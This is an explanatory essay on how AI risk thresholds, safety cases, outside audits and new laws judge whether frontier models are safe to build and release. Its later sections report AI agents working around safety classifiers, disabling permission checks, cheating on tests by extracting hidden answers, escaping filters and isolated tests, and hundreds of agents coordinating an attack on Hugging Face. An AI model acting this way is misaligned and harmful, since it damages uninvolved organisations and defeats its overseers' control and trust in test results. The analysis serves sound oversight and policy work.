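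Bengio thinks rational decision-making under such uncertainty leads to the precautionary principle. He says that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an AGI that nobody controls. He would accept a somewhat later cure for cancer as a result.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid every choice, because inaction is risky too. For example, banning a pesticide may protect people from poisoning but expose them to malaria. Bostrom similarly remarks that everyone dies if nobody builds AGI.

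Other philosophers have tried to repair the principle. Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, face a realistic threat of an unacceptable outcome, and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. People disagree about whether AGI meets the last condition. A healthy 25-year-old may be content to wait for AGI, but someone with a year to live has much more to gain from it.

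Daniel Steel added that a version of the precautionary principle must not rule out the same precaution it recommends, and that people should prefer the least burdensome precaution that deals with the threat. A short pause in training the largest models would probably meet these requirements. A permanent worldwide ban might not, because Bostrom lists a totalitarian system of enforcement among its possible results. Gardiner and Steel both answer Sunstein's objection, but anyone who uses their versions still has to compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting.

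### Four proposed standards

Navaie proposes that safety claims should need stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. He wants independent reviewers to check the claims, but there may be few such reviewers at present. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside test of its main claim. He sets no numerical limit, and his principle leaves open how much evidence is enough. Extinction is as severe and irreversible as a failure can be, so a critic could always ask for more evidence, while a developer could claim that almost any amount was proportionate.

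In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in 10 million a year. Because extinction is much worse, he sets the acceptable chance of it between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The same article reports that the heads of Google and Anthropic have put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm at 10% and 25%. Even if the 10% were spread over a century, the yearly risk would be 100,000 times the higher of Russell's limits.

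Russell's limit is lenient given that extinction would probably kill hundreds of thousands of times as many people as a bad meltdown, because it is only 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for meltdowns. But it is very strict if only people now alive count. Waiting a year to cut the risk from one in a million to one in 100 million would then save about 8,100 expected lives, and the delay would lose more lives than that if AGI could prevent even one in 7,000 of a year's deaths. The limit makes more sense if future people count too, or if people have a right not to be exposed to such a risk without their agreement.

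Other people would accept far more risk. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases at 2% each.

Levy and Perl treat choosing a limit as a value judgement and checking that a system meets it as a job for engineers. Engineers could not show by tests alone that AGI meets a limit as low as Russell's. By the rule of three, that would take 300 million independent trials without a disaster, and each trial would have to represent a year of AGI use. A developer would need a theory that ruled the disaster out, as physicists had for the particle colliders.

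Max Tegmark wants AI companies to publish an estimate of the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three of his students, names this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton's reported estimate of the risk before the first atomic bomb test. In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper report from May 2025, Tegmark says it is not enough for companies to say they feel good about their systems. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%, and hoped that a calculation agreed by several companies would create political pressure for safety.

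Companies could meet Tegmark's demand immediately, because it sets no maximum acceptable risk. Publishing the calculations would still be useful, since outsiders could challenge their assumptions. But the companies would be judging themselves, and if they all used the same method, their agreement would be weak evidence that the method was right.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, requires agreement instead of a number. Its signatories, who include Russell, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Scientists could reach such a consensus, as physicists largely did about the Large Hadron Collider. But somebody must decide which scientists count and how many may dissent. AI researchers who work for developers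 know the systems best and have the most to gain from approving them. A consensus can also be wrong, and its reliability depends on the evidence behind it.

Public support is a separate requirement, since people may reasonably refuse a risk that scientists consider small. Häggström points out that giving every person a veto would stop any project that affects many people. He favours elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and says no country has held one. Even such an election would settle the matter for only one country.

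### Is the number only an opinion?

Russell's and Tegmark's standards both require a probability for something that has never happened. Inside an AI laboratory, a "10%" chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). When lawyers in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI asked Russell whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, he replied that it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work" (PC Gamer, *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*).

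These numbers are opinions, some better supported than others. The Space Shuttle's engineers, who knew its parts, estimated its danger far better than its managers did. People who estimate the risk from AGI have much less evidence, and figures as far apart as 10% and 90% probably reflect their assumptions more than they reflect AGI itself.

Deciding whether to wait involves a judgement about the risk, even if no one gives a number. If a government rejects a one-year delay that would halve the risk of extinction, by the rule for waiting it is acting as if the risk were below about 1.5%, even if the delay would result in 60 million deaths. It may have good reasons, for instance that other countries would not stop, but it should be able to state them. A rough range is sometimes enough. Estimates of 10% and 90% are both far above Russell's limit, so people who accept that limit don't need to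 settle which is right.

An opinion based on little evidence should also change quickly when evidence arrives. In one of Bostrom's models, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true risk. If we ignore safety work between tests, one pass cuts the average to about 20%, and a second cuts it to 12%. But if every system could recognise the tests and pass them whatever its true risk, the average would stay at 50%.

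## What evidence do AI developers and governments accept today?

Developers release their most capable AI models based on their own tests, comparisons with earlier models, some outside testing and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Union and California require developers to manage the most serious risks and explain how they do it, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of these laws requires a proof of safety or sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

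### From threshold to release

A company first decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the new model, often in a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as a classifier (a second program that blocks dangerous requests), and asks people to try to get past them. Outside testers may also examine the model. Finally, the company decides whether to release it and publishes its reasons in a report called a system card.

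METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared three companies' policies in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were not good enough.

When a model reaches a threshold, its developer usually adds safeguards rather than halting. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

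### What Anthropic measured and what it judged

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out with the model on 22 September. The company gave further alignment results in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports one of the main figures. The table separates the measurements from the judgements:

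| Danger | What Anthropic measured | What Anthropic judged |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Results close to those of Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier | The model could help make known weapons but not novel ones |
| AI that speeds up AI research | No sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development because of AI | The model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers |
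| Hacking | Equal to or better than Mythos 5.1 on every reported test | There is no sign that it can develop novel methods of attack |
| Misalignment | Best score of any model so far on an automated audit, and about 85% fewer attempts to get around its limits than two earlier models | The risk of catastrophic harm is low |

Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5.5 and novel weapons depends on its earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed little from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines that threshold as functionally replacing rare expert talent, and says the company held its judgement "with some uncertainty". If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

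A test result can also reach a threshold and still be inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. These are good reasons to doubt the test, but they also mean that Anthropic released the model without knowing whether it had reached that tier.

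Measuring AI research presents a similar problem. In July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on impressions. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic also measures its own pace of development, which doesn't depend on a test that models can saturate, but a company can observe a doubling of its pace only after the doubling has begun.

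To test alignment, a program puts the model in simulated situations and grades its conduct. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that there were roughly 2,000 scenarios. Even if a type of misconduct never appeared in 2,000 independent scenarios, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to about once in 670 uses. The 85% reduction in the model's attempts to get around its limits is encouraging, but it is relative, so it doesn't show how often those attempts still occur. Anthropic described every attempt as "low severity and self-reported" and acknowledges that its tests cannot find every possible failure before release.

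Monitoring real use provides better evidence in one respect, because the situations are not simulated. Inside Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A rate just under that limit would mean nearly 100 cases in a day with a million responses. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no independent goal.

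Some results for Opus 5.5 were unfavourable. When tested as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) without the safeguards Anthropic adds in ordinary use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did slightly worse than its predecessor on single harmful requests, mainly about illegal drugs. A company that wanted only to reassure people could have left these results out, but readers can't tell from the card how much worse they would have had to be to stop the release.

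### An argument graded in words

Anthropic's judgement that the risk from misalignment is "low" comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which is in effect a safety case. The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm without being caught. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment which Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons for this second claim:

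- its experience with earlier models;
- experiments in which it deliberately used training meant to produce bad aims;
- the training it actually used;
- its tests of the finished models.

If such misalignment exists after all, the company claims that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Taken on their own, such words leave a wide range. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then

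0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

Another reader who takes the words to mean 1% and 80% gets

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%

In this example, which uses invented figures, the two readers agree with every word, but their answers differ by a factor of ten. The true risk of catastrophe from this source would be lower than either answer if the models also lacked the ability to cause one.

The four reasons are not fully independent either. Earlier models and the current ones could share a hidden fault, and a model that can recognise tests could pass the final ones despite that fault. Anthropic lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models' abilities or inclinations change suddenly as they get larger. Critics can therefore see where the argument may be weak, which was much harder with the first big study of reactor safety.

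Earlier in the year, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still relied on a "very low" rating for a comparable model. Six days later, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. The company then raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Raising the rating was the right response, but the earlier tests had not led Anthropic to expect the break-ins, and it kept releasing models at the higher rating.

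### A promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer might leave less careful ones in the lead and make the world less safe.

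In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes safety goals in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and explains the overall risk from its models in regular Risk Reports. Under the old policy, certain safeguards had to be in place when a model reached a threshold. The new policy requires an argument that the company finds good enough. Such an argument can address dangers that no threshold covers, but the company can more easily weaken it when a competitor is close to catching up. By August, Anthropic had already revised two of its thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel weapons.

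Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the promise. In August, after the break-ins, it halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Outsiders who wanted such a pause would now have to persuade the company, whereas under the old policy they could have accused it of breaking its word if it had carried on.

### What outside testers could check

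Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it under an unpaid agreement. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR wrote a summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic says the outside results agreed with its own judgement about AI research. The results are not evidence for its judgement about misalignment, which METR did not assess. METR also did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any of its own thresholds. Outside testers can still find things that a company has missed. One tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as minor and published it.

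OpenAI had more control over what outsiders could say. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR still reported that it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR could not give a firm figure for the model's abilities because the result depended heavily on how it scored the cheating.

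*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Most outside assessments use only public information. When developers share more, they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

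They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and who makes decisions about safety. They also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, since changing a model can make an audit out of date within days. Some of them work for organisations that would probably carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. But Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted part of the argument. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and both companies promised to admit them.

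### The break-in at Hugging Face

When developers decide whether to release a model, they assume that testing it is safe. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR investigated afterwards and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

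The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI reported that it realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Both the barriers around the agents and OpenAI's monitoring had failed. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR had seen milder behaviour of this kind in June, when Sol looked for hidden tests and answers. OpenAI therefore had a warning that a model might attack the scoring instead of doing the task, but no warning that hundreds of agents would do so together on another company's computers.

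OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters cited a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

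People who favour learning by building can find support in this. The July attack apparently killed nobody, outsiders investigated it, and OpenAI changed its tests. OpenAI then held back a model because of a test result, before it could harm the public. Aviation is supposed to respond to accidents in the same way, and OpenAI acted much faster than Merck did over rofecoxib.

The same events also support the critics. OpenAI began the repairs only after its agents had attacked a company that had never agreed to take part in the test, and that company reported the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were behind it. Two months later, in September, another agent got past a barrier even though OpenAI had strengthened its controls, which shows that one round of repairs was not enough. The shelved release does show that a test can stop a model its developer wants to sell. People could learn these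 lessons because the agents did limited damage and could still be shut down.

### Safety cases that begin too late

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to release. Most later work has focused on release, and Feakins and colleagues think this leaves out much of what makes safety cases useful in other industries.

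In those industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An AI developer working this way would consider early whether to remove dangerous biological information from the training data, and whether a more capable design was worth having if it made the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues find little of this in the AI literature, where the typical argument is that developers looked for dangerous behaviour in a finished model and did not find it.

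Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published example claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites test results, but doesn't argue that those results justify the claim. Another proposal treats a company's safety culture as relevant mainly to weaker systems. They think culture matters more as systems become more capable, because a careless organisation can then do more damage.

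Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that writing safety cases is bad for people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on people doing the work properly. A developer with a product to sell may just confirm what it already believes, as the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case did.

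Anthropic's August report addresses part of the criticism by including training and the use of models inside the company. The Hugging Face attack strengthens the criticism, because the harm came from a test rather than a release. In September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which covers a stage that most earlier work had neglected.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

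A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign it must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, allow a margin for error, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must generally use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already known to be safe. They may estimate the risk in numbers or in words. Of these rules, the code comes closest to a standard of evidence for AI, but developers choose how much risk is acceptable.

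California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. They must normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. The law's definition of a catastrophe requires an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But the law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, whereas aviation regulators set one for every class of failure.

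In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It said that its Preparedness Framework, which contains its risk thresholds, remained the basis of its approach and went beyond the law in places. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. Covering internal models matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

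New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, officials can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its published safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and decides how much evidence is enough.
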